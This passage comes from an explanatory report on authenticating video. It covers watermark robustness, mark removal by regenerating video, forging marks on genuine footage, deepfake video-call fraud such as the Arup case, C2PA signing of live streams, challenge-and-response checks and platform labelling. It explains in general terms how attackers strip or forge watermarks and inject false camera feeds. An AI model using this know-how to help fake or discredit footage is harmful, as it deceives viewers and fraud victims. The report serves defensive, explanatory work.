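These figures don't include video compression, which Fernandez and colleagues tested for the original Video Seal. The extractor read 99% of the bits correctly on unaltered videos, 85% after either compression or changes such as cropping and rotation, and 73% after combinations of compression, cropping and a change in brightness.

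Whether 73%, or about 70 of the 96 bits, is enough depends on the threshold. An average clip would just pass the threshold of 67 bits that Jiang and colleagues used, which gives a theoretical false positive rate below 0.01%. The same clip would fail at a threshold of 75, which would allow only about 14 false positives in a billion unmarked uploads. A platform that checks every upload needs the stricter threshold, but its videos are also the most likely to have been edited and compressed several times.

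Jiang and colleagues found that all four of their watermarks were reliable on unaltered videos. Blurring, averaging neighbouring frames, and dropping or swapping frames did little damage. Compression did more damage, and detectors began to miss marks from every method when it was strong enough to make the picture visibly worse.

Figures are harder to find for marked video that someone has filmed from a screen. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the mark is meant to remain readable after a screenshot, but a screenshot copies the displayed picture digitally, whereas a camera adds moiré, flicker and its own processing. Jiang and colleagues didn't test filmed copies. A mark that survived filming could expose a synthetic clip that someone had filmed with a signing camera.

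### Erasing a mark with another model

Ordinary editing keeps most of a picture's fine detail. A generative model can redraw the whole video so that it looks the same to a viewer, but the fine detail that held the mark is replaced.

*Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* (2026) tested watermarks on video from two generators, HunyuanVideo and Wan2.2. Most of the robust watermarks were still easy to detect after conventional edits. But after regeneration, the detectors for three video watermarks read only 49.8% to 50.3% of the bits correctly, no better than guessing. At that accuracy, averaging more frames can't recover the message, and loosening the detection threshold would flag unmarked videos just as often as marked ones.

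Google trained SynthID to withstand some weaker regeneration models. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. That may stop casual users. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, and Indicator, a publication about online deception, both mention tools or websites that claim to remove SynthID marks, but neither says whether they work.

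A different model can also turn a marked picture into a video. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) describes a watermark trained to stay readable in the resulting video and reports tests on two generators. The mark may still weaken if the video model changes the first frame substantially or works very differently from the models used in training, so a newsroom can't assume that the mark on a synthetic photograph will remain readable after someone animates it.

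### False marks on real footage

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine recording might instead add a forged watermark. If the flood footage is real but embarrasses a local official, the forgery would give the official apparent proof that AI made it.

Jiang and colleagues found that everyday edits almost never produced a false mark. Forging one was difficult for an attacker who could only submit videos to the detector and see its results. But an attacker with a complete copy of the detector could make every genuine video in the test pass as marked, with changes small enough to preserve its appearance. This was true of all three watermarks tested this way. Forging a mark took smaller changes than removing one. The researchers attribute this to developers training their systems to resist removal and largely ignoring forgery.

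The security of a mark therefore depends heavily on keeping the detector's workings secret. This conflicts with the openness of a system such as Video Seal, which lets outsiders test it properly. Giving the public access to a detector is also risky, because Jiang and colleagues could remove marks by checking altered versions of a video enough times, even without a copy of the detector. A company can limit how many checks each person makes, but a newsroom that handles thousands of clips may then reach the limit too.

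Google also makes each SynthID pattern depend on the picture it marks, which is meant to stop people from moving a mark from one picture to another. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company also keep a database of compact descriptions of everything its models generate, and count a marked file as synthetic only if it resembles something in the database. This would protect genuine footage well, since a camera's recording of a real flood shouldn't match anything the generator had made. But storage costs and accidental matches grow with the size of the database, so the company might have to delete older entries.

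### The argument that no mark can be strong

The theoretical case against watermarks comes from Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as compression or cropping. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker has two abilities:

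- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, repeated often enough, can lead to a wide range of other good outputs.

The proof starts from a detector's need for a low false positive rate, which means that marked videos must be a small fraction of all the good videos that could answer a request. An attacker who makes enough random changes to a marked video, keeping only those that preserve quality, will eventually reach a good video that the detector doesn't report as marked. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even the name of the watermarking system.

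The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the original video. An attacker who wants a fake video of a flooded street can accept a different street if it is equally convincing. One who needs a particular person to say particular words has less freedom, but many versions may still be acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. A model that can make a good video can probably also recognise one, and better models can change a video without spoiling it. They tested the idea on text and still images but not on video. For one text watermark, the detector's average score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above normal to 1.6, just below the usual cut-off, and the text lost little quality.

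*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) found the method much less reliable in practice. The random changes took a long time to make the text different enough from the original, and automatic judges of quality made mistakes. One program needed 213 seconds for each step. The study tested only text, with a few human judges, but it shows a gap between the theorem and a usable attack. The theorem guarantees eventual success if its assumptions hold, but not that removing a mark will take little time or computation.

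That reply is less reassuring for video. *Erase the Mark, Preserve the Motion* reports that a model removed three watermarks by regenerating the video, without the slow random search that hindered the attack on text. These results don't prove that every video watermark will fail, and a developer could train a new one to resist the same model. But the developer has to mark a video before knowing which models people will have in five years. Gowal and colleagues similarly point out that a company can improve its detector at any time but can't change the mark on videos that people have already downloaded.

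Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks remain useful because they can make large-scale misinformation more expensive and help companies keep synthetic material out of their training data.

### Generators that nobody can oblige

A watermark can be technically perfect and still miss most synthetic video if few generators use it. The share of synthetic clips that a detector finds is roughly:

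share from generators that add a mark it can read × share of marks that survive

In a hypothetical case where 60% of synthetic clips carry a readable mark at first and 90% of those marks survive, a detector would find 54% of synthetic clips. Making the mark indestructible would raise that only to 60%. The detector would find a smaller share of clips made to deceive, because a forger can choose a generator that adds no mark.

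Open-weight models are the hardest to cover. If a separate program adds the mark after generation, someone running the model on their own computer can leave that program out. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) builds the mark into the decoder, on the argument that users can't easily bypass or replace a part the model needs to produce a picture. This would make removal harder for most people, but Chou and colleagues replaced a generator's decoder just to make it faster, so it may not stop a skilled developer. Gowal and colleagues warn that a mark is particularly easy to remove when the watermarking model is public.

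Some laws now require marking, but they can't add it to the output of model copies that people already have. A developer outside the laws' jurisdiction may also see no benefit in marking its output.

### Who marks video in late 2026

Google has the widest coverage. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that SynthID marked all of Google's AI-generated imagery. A year later, the company counted more than 180 billion marked items, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). The total doesn't show how many are videos. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners.

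| Company | What is known about its SynthID marks | Does this include video? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | All AI-generated imagery | Yes, including Veo 3 |
| Nvidia | Output of its Cosmos preview service | Yes |
| OpenAI | Output of its generative tools, with a public checker for images | Unconfirmed |
| Kakao | Some output, which Google's detector can read | Unconfirmed |
| ElevenLabs | Adoption announced | Unconfirmed |
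| Apple | Generated images and AI-edited photos | None announced |

Massin doesn't mention Runway, Decart or Midjourney. They may use marks of their own, but Google's detector isn't known to read them.

Apple's support for SynthID marks is limited. WinBuzzer's *Apple´s Image Playground Catches Up With Realistic AI Images* (2026) reported that iOS 27 adds them to pictures from Image Playground, Apple's image generator. iThinkDifferent's *Apple Intelligence adds AI photo editing, Safari alerts, photorealistic images* adds that pictures edited with AI in the Photos app also get one. Neither article mentions video. Reference Image, which authenticates camera photos, is a separate feature, as Engadget's *Apple may introduce a photo authentication tool in iOS 27* explained before the launch. An iPhone 18 Pro can mark some pictures as AI output and authenticate others as camera output, but most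 ordinary photos get neither.

### Who can check

When Google announced its detector in 2025, only early testers could use it, and journalists and researchers had to join a waiting list, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Indicator reported that by May 2026, Google had built SynthID checks into the Gemini app, Lens, parts of its search engine and Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI also had a checking website, but it only worked for images.

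Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to check for content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. People can upload images, video or audio. Simons lists Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as the companies whose marks the detector can read. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that the detector would work with Apple's models "soon".

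Businesses that want to check files automatically have fewer options for video. InfoQ (2026) described a Google service for companies that accepts only images. The service covers other companies' models and looks for visual signs of AI, so its results have the uncertainties of ordinary AI detection as well as those of a watermark.

### Reading the result

Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, warned that the detector can't catch every fake. The likelihood ratio used for sensor noise shows how differently a newsroom should treat a detected mark and a missing one. Suppose a detector finds marks in 40% of all synthetic clips and wrongly reports a mark in one in 100 million genuine clips. A detected mark is then 40 million times as likely in a synthetic clip as in a genuine one. An editor who began with even odds would be almost certain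 that a clip with a detected mark was synthetic. If the detector found no mark, there would still be a substantial chance that the clip was synthetic, as in the earlier example of 100 clips.

Deliberately forged marks could be a much bigger problem than chance false detections. If people put false marks on one in 10,000 genuine clips of contested events, the ratio for a detected mark would fall from 40 million to about 4,000. A mark would still be strong evidence that a clip was generated, but an official who wants to discredit a particular recording may forge a mark on that one.

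Real footage may also carry a genuine mark. Google's detector covers AI-edited files as well as AI-generated ones, so a resident who used an AI tool to brighten real flood footage could end up with a marked file. Before calling the clip fake, an editor should ask which tool the resident used and request the original recording.

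## Can a live call or broadcast be authenticated?

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. He set aside his initial doubts and sent the callers $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Arup later confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images, according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

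A senior police officer said that the fraudsters in this case had recorded the videos in advance and that nobody in them talked with the employee (HKFP, 2024), though people often cite the case as a live deepfake. Everyone on the call except the employee was an imitation, built from video and audio that the fraudsters had found on YouTube. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the fraud, but asking one is a less reliable test now that a synthetic face can answer within a fraction of a second.

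The callers in a more recent American case apparently did hold conversations. On 5 November 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men over a fraud that allegedly took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that the callers imitated a chief executive's voice or image, then referred the employee to outside lawyers, whom they also imitated with AI. The alleged losses include nearly $5 million from a hospital in Missouri and $11.5 million from a British technology company. No court has tested the allegations, and the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) lists all three extradition requests as pending. The $129 million also includes losses from calls that used only a cloned voice, so it doesn't measure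 losses from false video.

Stone (2026) reports in *Deepfake Crypto Scams* that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. These figures are broader still, since many of the complaints concerned false investment advertisements, but they omit victims who never realised that AI was involved.

### What the person on the call can't do

An employee on a live call may have to decide within minutes whether to trust the video, and there is no original file to ask for. An editor checking a recorded clip can spend a day on it, request the original file and send the phone to a specialist. Calling software also compresses the picture heavily and lowers its quality whenever the connection weakens, which destroys much of the fine detail that detectors and sensor-noise tests rely on. Recording the call at the receiving end does not recover that detail.

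Software can also stand in for the camera. On a laptop, a calling app usually accepts video from any program that registers with the operating system as a camera. People use these programs, for example, to blur a background or combine their face with slides, so a service that blocked all such programs would also block honest callers.

Injecting video in this way leaves different evidence from wearing a mask or holding a screen in front of a real camera, which biometrics specialists call a presentation attack. The table shows what each kind of check could find.

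| Check | Mask or screen in front of a real camera | Injected video |
|---|---|---|
| Depth measured by the caller's device | May reveal a flat screen, but not a good mask | Helps only if the depth data is genuine |
| Signature from the camera | Valid, because the camera recorded the scene | Missing or invalid, unless the attacker can also use the key |
| Inspection of the device and its software | Finds nothing wrong | May find the program that replaced the camera |
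| Call to the real person on a known number | Exposes the impostor | Exposes the impostor |

Jang described an attack on the link between sensor and processor. This is also an injection, but it requires work on the hardware, which a fraudster doesn't need to do on an ordinary laptop.

### Signing a stream that hasn't ended

Broadcasters now have a standard way to sign live video. C2PA (2026) announced in February that version 2.3 of its standard supports live broadcasts and streams. Each segment of the stream is signed separately. Irdeto, a video security company, explains in *Extending trust into live video with C2PA* (2026) that the hash tree that protects a recorded video doesn't work for live video because the software can build it only once it has the whole file. Streaming services already divide video into segments, typically one to ten seconds long, so that players can switch to a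 lower quality when the connection slows.

The standard offers two methods. In the one that adds less data, a short opening segment contains the full manifest and the public halves of session keys, which are temporary keys for signing that stream. Each later segment carries only a small signature and its position in the sequence. The player checks the manifest once and then uses the session keys to check each segment, according to *VSI/EMSG Validation*, a guide to open-source code from the Streaming Video Technology Alliance, an industry group.

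The other method puts a complete manifest in every segment, and each manifest identifies the one before it. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation* explains that this needs neither an opening segment nor session keys. However, session keys added only 0.56% to the size of the stream in a prototype, compared with about 5% for complete manifests in earlier work on streams below 1.5 megabits a second, according to Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026). For an hour of video at 1.5 megabits a second, which takes 675 megabytes, session keys would add about 4 megabytes and complete manifests about 34.

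Signing itself causes little delay. Suppose a broadcaster streams the flood at 6 megabits a second in four-second segments. Each segment holds 3 megabytes, which a processor that hashes 300 megabytes a second can handle in 10 milliseconds, and signing the hash adds little to that. The longer delay comes from waiting for the segment to end, because the signer can't finish before then. Ordinary segmented streaming already involves that wait, but some low-delay services start showing a segment before all of it has arrived. Their viewers would see up to four seconds of video before the player could verify it.

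Now suppose a viewer starts watching 20 minutes into the flood broadcast, when segment 301 is arriving.

| What happens | With session keys | With a complete manifest in each segment |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer joins at segment 301 | The player loads the opening segment, then verifies 301 | The player verifies 301 but can't compare it with 300 |
| Segment 305 is missing | The player reports a gap in the numbering | Segment 306 refers to a manifest the player hasn't seen |
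| Someone alters segment 310 | Verification fails for 310 | Verification fails for 310 |
| The viewer wants to know whether 1 to 300 were genuine | The player has to fetch and check them | The player has to fetch and check them |

A viewer who joins late therefore gets almost the same protection as everyone else from that point on. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Results and Error Codes* shows that the software can also detect segments that arrive in the wrong order. As with surveillance video, though, a gap doesn't show whether the network lost the segment or somebody removed it.

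Session keys also limit the damage if a key is stolen. The broadcaster can keep its main private key in secure hardware and use it only to sign manifests, while the streaming server handles session keys that soon expire. A thief could sign false segments with a stolen session key, but only for as long as players accept it. Players also have to enforce the expiry date to block replays, because a repeat of yesterday's whole stream would contain yesterday's valid signatures.

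### Who signs the stream

The signature on a live stream often comes from a server, which may have no information about the camera. stream.place, a live-streaming service, divides incoming video into one-second pieces on its own server and signs each with the streamer's private key, which the streamer has to give the server when the stream starts. A valid signature therefore ties the video to an account, and viewers must trust the server not to use the key for anything else.

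Norsk, a product for building live broadcasts, "signs whatever it's given" by default, according to its documentation. If someone fed it a synthetic video of a flood, it would produce a correctly signed stream of that video. A broadcaster can instead set Norsk to verify signatures on the incoming video and link its own manifests to them. The software then warns when a segment arrives without a verified source, but still signs the segment.

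A broadcaster's signature is still useful. If a fake channel copies a public broadcaster's logo and presenter, viewers with a suitable player could see that the broadcaster never signed the stream. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. The signer of a live broadcast is usually the organisation that chose the pictures. Viewers have relied on such organisations for decades, and the signature lets them confirm which one they are watching.

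### Trials by broadcasters

Broadcasters have tested most parts of the route from camera to viewer, but mainly with recorded footage. IBC's *Stamping Your Content* (2025), from a project at a broadcasting trade show, followed news video through capture, editing and delivery. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's later demonstration, *Verified Video*, a clip from Sony's PXW-Z300 camcorder kept its credentials through editing in Adobe Premiere and reached a player built by the German broadcaster WDR. The clip was recorded, but the player uses the same streaming technology as many live services, so WDR has solved part of the problem of authenticating live video.

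Sony and Reuters came closer to live authentication in September 2026 with a near-live system. Priestley (2026), in *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*, reported that the system maintains a chain of authenticity through editing, packaging and distribution. The delay matters because even a short wait gives software time to package and sign the footage. Haller has published a demonstration, based on version 2.3, in which a player checks each segment of a stream during playback, and expects many broadcasters could adopt the method without redesigning their whole system. No public trial appears to have carried signatures from a camera's secure hardware through a fully live broadcast to ordinary viewers.

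Traditional broadcasting has a further problem because it doesn't always use the internet. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reported from a conference in Tokyo that Japanese broadcasters can't carry C2PA data on the broadcast signal. The committee behind the widely used H.264, H.265 and H.266 video formats has developed a way to embed signatures in the compressed video, which may suit broadcast signals better. Common rules are still some way off. In November 2026, the television engineering society SMPTE published a report with requirements for authenticity and recommendations for "potential standards development", according to Priestley (2026), in *SMPTE publishes engineering report on content authenticity*.

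### Why calls don't carry the signature

As of December 2026, no major calling service, including Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and FaceTime, is publicly known to carry a camera's signature to the other person. C2PA designed its live methods for segmented streams, but calling software sends small packets continuously and adjusts the picture as it goes. Conversation would be almost impossible if each person had to wait for the other's next one-second segment.

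The camera's signature would also stop matching once the app blurred the background or compressed the picture. The app could instead sign the processed video, with attestation to show that it is genuine software on an unmodified phone. The receiver would then have to trust the app and operating system, as with Google's Pixel camera, and Buchanan's forgeries showed how an attacker can defeat that arrangement. App signing would still make fraud harder than it is today. Laptops are a bigger obstacle because their owners can install almost anything, and many use separate webcams with no signing key.

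End-to-end encryption prevents outsiders from reading or changing a call on its way between two devices, but it doesn't verify that the video came from a camera. If a program on the caller's laptop has replaced the camera feed with false video, the app encrypts that video and delivers it intact.

### Asking the caller to move

If the video has no signature, the receiver can test it with a challenge-and-response check, which means asking for something a forger couldn't have prepared. The Arup callers couldn't have passed even a simple check if, as the police said, all their video was prerecorded.

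Live face replacement is harder to catch. *GOTCHA*, by Mittal, Hegde and Memon, looked for requests, or "challenges", that such software handles badly, such as turning the head or covering part of the face. They collected videos of people performing eight challenges and replaced the faces using deepfake generators. The challenges visibly damaged the false faces. Human judges distinguished real from fake videos with an AUC of 0.886, and an automatic score reached 0.801, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

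Those results support the idea, but the generators tested date from the early 2020s. A developer who knows that fraud checks involve a hand across the face can train a model on pictures of exactly that, and ordinary customers also want this improvement because people touch their faces on calls. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on the real-time systems of 2026.

A slow response is also evidence of a fake, but weak evidence, because ordinary connection delays vary. Luo and colleagues' live face replacement lags by almost two seconds, which a receiver might notice after asking the caller to raise a hand. But the older method in their comparison adds less delay than the normal variation on many connections, so a quick response is no evidence that the face is real.

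Requests also burden honest callers. Someone with limited movement may be unable to turn their head, and a junior employee may be afraid to ask the chief executive to do so. An automated check at the start of every call would remove the embarrassment of asking, but it wouldn't detect someone taking over the camera later in the call.

### Testing with light

A calling app can also issue a challenge without asking the caller to do anything. *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination* (Gerstner and Farid, 2022) proposes changing the colour of the caller's screen and checking for the same change on their face. If the screen turns slightly redder, a real face in front of it should reflect slightly redder light.

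Flashing random colours on the caller's screen and checking for their reflection works well against recordings. If the app chooses between two colours at random 20 times, a recording would match the whole sequence by chance about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰). The check is less reliable against a live generator, which may learn to reproduce the effect of changing light. Sunlight, a bright lamp or distance from the screen can also make the reflection too faint to detect, so an honest caller beside a window may fail.

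*Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* (2025), by Michael, Hao and colleagues at Cornell University, describes a way to authenticate video using the room's lights. Lamps flicker in a secret pattern so faint that it looks like ordinary noise, and any camera in the room records it without special hardware. Someone who knows a lamp's code can extract a rough version of the scene as lit by that lamp and compare it with the video. If a forger has removed a person or changed a face, the two won't match. If the forger has cut out ten seconds, the pattern jumps.

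The detector finds such a weak signal by combining many frames. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the code changes a patch of the picture by 1% while random noise changes it by 5% in each frame. Averaging over *n* frames reduces the noise to:

5% ÷ √*n*

After one second at 30 frames a second, the remaining noise is about 0.9%, nearly as large as the signal. After ten seconds it is 0.3%, less than a third of the signal. Heavy compression would increase the time needed, because encoders save data by discarding faint changes.

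Coded light is better suited to a press conference than to a private call. The organiser controls the room and can later check footage from anyone who filmed there, even on an old phone. It doesn't help an employee whose caller is at home, because the caller controls the lighting. It also can't protect footage of a flooded street in daylight unless somebody has installed coded lights there that are bright enough to register. Michael and colleagues designed it for forensic video analysis, and their results don't include an error rate for deciding during a call whether a face is real.

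### How laboratories test for injected video

Banks and other companies that check identities by video have the most developed standards. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers masks, prints and screens shown to a camera, but a system can pass its tests and still accept injected video. The European standards body CEN therefore published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It distinguishes the method of injection from the false material, such as a deepfake, so that a laboratory can test combinations of the two. ISO and IEC have since begun work on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456.

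In the United States, NIST's 2025 guidelines on digital identity call for technical controls to increase confidence that video came from a genuine sensor. Software can check for signs of a substitute camera, a simulated phone or a modified operating system, and it can separately analyse the picture. Both checks are useful because either may catch a fake that the other misses.

A certificate from such a test doesn't rule out successful attacks. If a laboratory makes 300 attempts and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, so it doesn't cover a new method that a fraudster invents.

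The standards also concern identity checks, in which a bank can require its own app and refuse customers whose devices fail. Ordinary calling services can't expect the same results from these checks, because a company can't easily refuse a call from an important client who uses an old laptop.

### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms if it checked every call. Suppose one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, and the detector catches 90% of impostors but wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers. In a million calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 impostors and also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine callers. About 99% of the alarms would be false, and catching all 100 impostors would hardly change that.

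The table compares this with a stricter detector and with a company that checks only urgent payment requests, of which one in 20 is assumed to be fraudulent.

| Calls checked | False positive rate | Correct alarms per million calls | False alarms per million calls | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |
| All calls | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Urgent payment requests only | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |

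Staff who see 111 false alarms for every correct one will soon ignore them. The same detector becomes useful when a company applies it only to risky requests.

The assumed detector also outperforms the published challenge results. Any detector that catches 90% of fakes at a 1% false positive rate must have an AUC of at least 0.89, slightly above what the human judges in *GOTCHA* achieved and well above the automatic score. Fraudsters can also call repeatedly, and if each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting past the detector, at least one of seven attempts is more likely than not to succeed.

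### Calling the real person back

An employee who doubts a caller claiming to be the chief financial officer can hang up and call the officer on a number from the company directory. This verifies the person's identity without relying on the picture, so it works equally well against recorded video, live synthesis and a human impersonator with good make-up, and it remains useful as generators improve.

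The employee must choose the channel used to confirm a request, because a scammer can supply a fake one. In the American case, the callers allegedly did this by passing victims to fake lawyers. A phone number in the meeting invitation gives no independent evidence, nor does a colleague who joins the same call, since everyone on the Arup call except the employee was fake. Stone similarly advises checking a request through a channel that the scammer doesn't control.

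A company that makes 2,000 large transfers a year and spends two minutes confirming each by call would need about 67 hours of staff time, a small expense compared with the sums involved. If it required the call no matter who requested the transfer, the chief executive would expect it, and employees wouldn't have to accuse an executive of being fake.

A shared secret can help when there is no time to call back. For example, a family might agree in person on a word for emergencies. This suits the frauds described in INTERPOL (2026), a public campaign about criminals who use AI to imitate friends, colleagues and relatives. The word becomes unsafe once an impostor has heard it, so the person asking for help should have to say it first. A one-time code from a separate device avoids that weakness. An impostor has a one in a million chance of guessing a six-digit code on each try, but could still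 trick its owner into reading it aloud.

None of this protects a company if the real chief financial officer is acting dishonestly or under threat. The company needs a second person to approve the payment.

Confirming identity is also much less useful to a newsroom. If a resident offers live video of a flooded street, an editor can call back and confirm the resident's identity, but the street in the video may still be generated. Because the video is live, the editor could ask the resident to walk to the corner and point the camera at a particular shop, which isn't possible with a recorded clip, and then compare the view with a live picture from someone else nearby.

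## Why do so few viewers ever see a proof of origin?

A camera's signature can disappear at almost every step between the lens and the viewer's screen, usually without anyone intending it. For example, if a resident films a flooded street on a phone that can sign video, and a friend later posts the clip on a large platform, the signature may be lost before viewers see the clip.

### Where the clip loses its proof

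The camera may not sign the clip. Lynch and Hanna note that the Pixel 10's camera app signs every photo automatically. But Sony's customers have to install a licence first, and owners of the newest iPhones have to select Reference mode before they take a picture.

The resident then trims the clip. If the editing app doesn't support C2PA, it saves a new file with no manifest. An app that does support it records the edit, but the clip may still lose YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label, which appears only on videos with no edits to sound or picture. Blurring a child's face, for example, would disqualify the clip. YouTube also warns that saving a file to a phone's photo album may break the chain of provenance if the album doesn't support version 2.1 or later of the standard.

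Next, the friend receives the clip through a messaging app, which compresses it to save data, and the platform compresses it again. Either step changes the bytes that the camera signed. Even if the signature reaches YouTube intact, viewers can miss the label, which appears in a section called "How this content was made" that they see only after expanding the video's description.

The table shows how quickly these losses add up if 1,000 viewers each watch a flood clip from a different resident. All the percentages are invented.

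| Step | Share that keeps its proof | Clips left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera can sign video and the feature is on | 10% | 100 |
| The editing software supports the standard | 60% | 60 |
| The messaging app leaves the file intact | 50% | 30 |
| The platform reads the signature and adds a label | 50% | 15 |
| The viewer opens the description | 10% | 1 or 2 |

If every phone signed video, about 15 viewers would see a label instead of one or two. Moving the label from the description to the video would help as much, and the platform could do that without waiting for anyone to buy a new phone.

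### What happened when journalists uploaded marked files

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was "Altered or synthetic content", in a note in the description.

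In a later and larger audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit.

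The Post's test checked whether the original data was still there for anyone to inspect, while Indicator's counted labels. A platform can read the data, add a label and then delete the data. Viewers then have to trust the platform, because they can no longer check the signature themselves.

Both tests also used synthetic files. A camera's signature is stored in the same kind of manifest, so a platform that strips the manifest from synthetic files will probably strip it from camera footage too. Its labelling could differ, though, because recognising camera footage is a separate feature. YouTube has that feature, as Buchanan's forged label showed, but platforms that promise to label AI content haven't necessarily promised to label camera footage.

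Some of the failures began before the upload. Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos made on its meta.ai site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device used for the upload also affected the result.

Brendan Quinn, who runs the news standards body IPTC, told Indicator that platforms could adopt C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". That is fair for labels, because a platform can check the signature when the file arrives, before re-encoding it. Passing on a proof that viewers can check takes more work, because the platform has to sign a new manifest for each version it serves or offer the original file.

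### Platforms are mostly labelling AI

The platforms' recent changes focus on identifying synthetic content. In July 2026, TikTok announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, expanding its detection of AI content and adding a guide for users (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026). In November, X was testing software that detects and tags posts that may be AI-generated (Hutchinson, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, 2026).

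Hutchinson's *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (2026) reported on 2 December that Meta expects Instagram creators to do more to label their own AI images and videos. The same day, Hutchinson's *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (2026) described new rules that limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. These limits give honest creators a reason to label their work, but someone who posts fake footage of a flood to deceive people won't label it, so Facebook still has to detect it by other means.

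None of these measures would tell a viewer that the resident's clip came from a camera. At best, the clip would carry no AI label, just like every synthetic clip that the platform missed.

### Which cameras can sign

A manufacturer can say a camera supports C2PA without putting it through the conformance programme. Before that programme existed, verifiers relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on that list work until they expire, and files signed with them before then remain valid under the older rules. C2PA encourages verifiers to show whether a signature depends on the interim list or the current one, but a viewer who sees only the words "Content Credentials" can't tell which it is.

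The table describes the situation in late 2026. For several manufacturers, it relies on SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a company blog post that lists them as having C2PA-capable products.

| Product | What it signs | Status under C2PA's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every photo from the built-in camera app, with video announced | Certified at Level 2 |
| Sony, service for news organisations | Photos, and video on eleven models | Supports the standard, certification unconfirmed |
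| Sony, service for other photographers | Photos only | Supports the standard, certification unconfirmed |
| Leica, Canon, Fujifilm and Panasonic | Photos on some models | Claimed support, certification unconfirmed |
| Nikon Z6III | Nothing since Nikon suspended its service | Nikon revoked the certificates |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | Only photos made or edited with AI | Claimed support, certification unconfirmed |
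| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photos in Reference mode | Separate system |

Proof of origin is much less widely available for video than for photos. Sony states on its page for photographers that the service doesn't support video as of December 2026, so a freelancer without access to the news service can't get the same proof as an agency using the same camera. Samsung's limited support leaves an even larger gap, because an ordinary photo from a Galaxy S25 carries no credentials and SoftwareSeni calls Samsung the world's largest smartphone maker by volume.

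Access to Apple's system also depends on where people live. According to The Next Web's *Apple's iPhone 18 Pro has variable aperture*, people in the European Union could develop and view reference images at launch but couldn't capture them, so they couldn't use the new sensor's signature. The feature was missing altogether in China, which Apple attributed to regulatory requirements.

### What the law requires in Europe

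Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output. Lawmakers changed the timetable in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is now in force. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, while older ones had until 2 December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement gives the same deadline.

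That grace period has ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and stressed that it is voluntary. Companies still have a reason to sign, because the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Separately, deepfakes have needed a clear, visible label since 2 August.

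Article 50 concerns synthetic material. It doesn't require a camera to sign genuine footage, or a platform to preserve the signature.

### What the law requires in California

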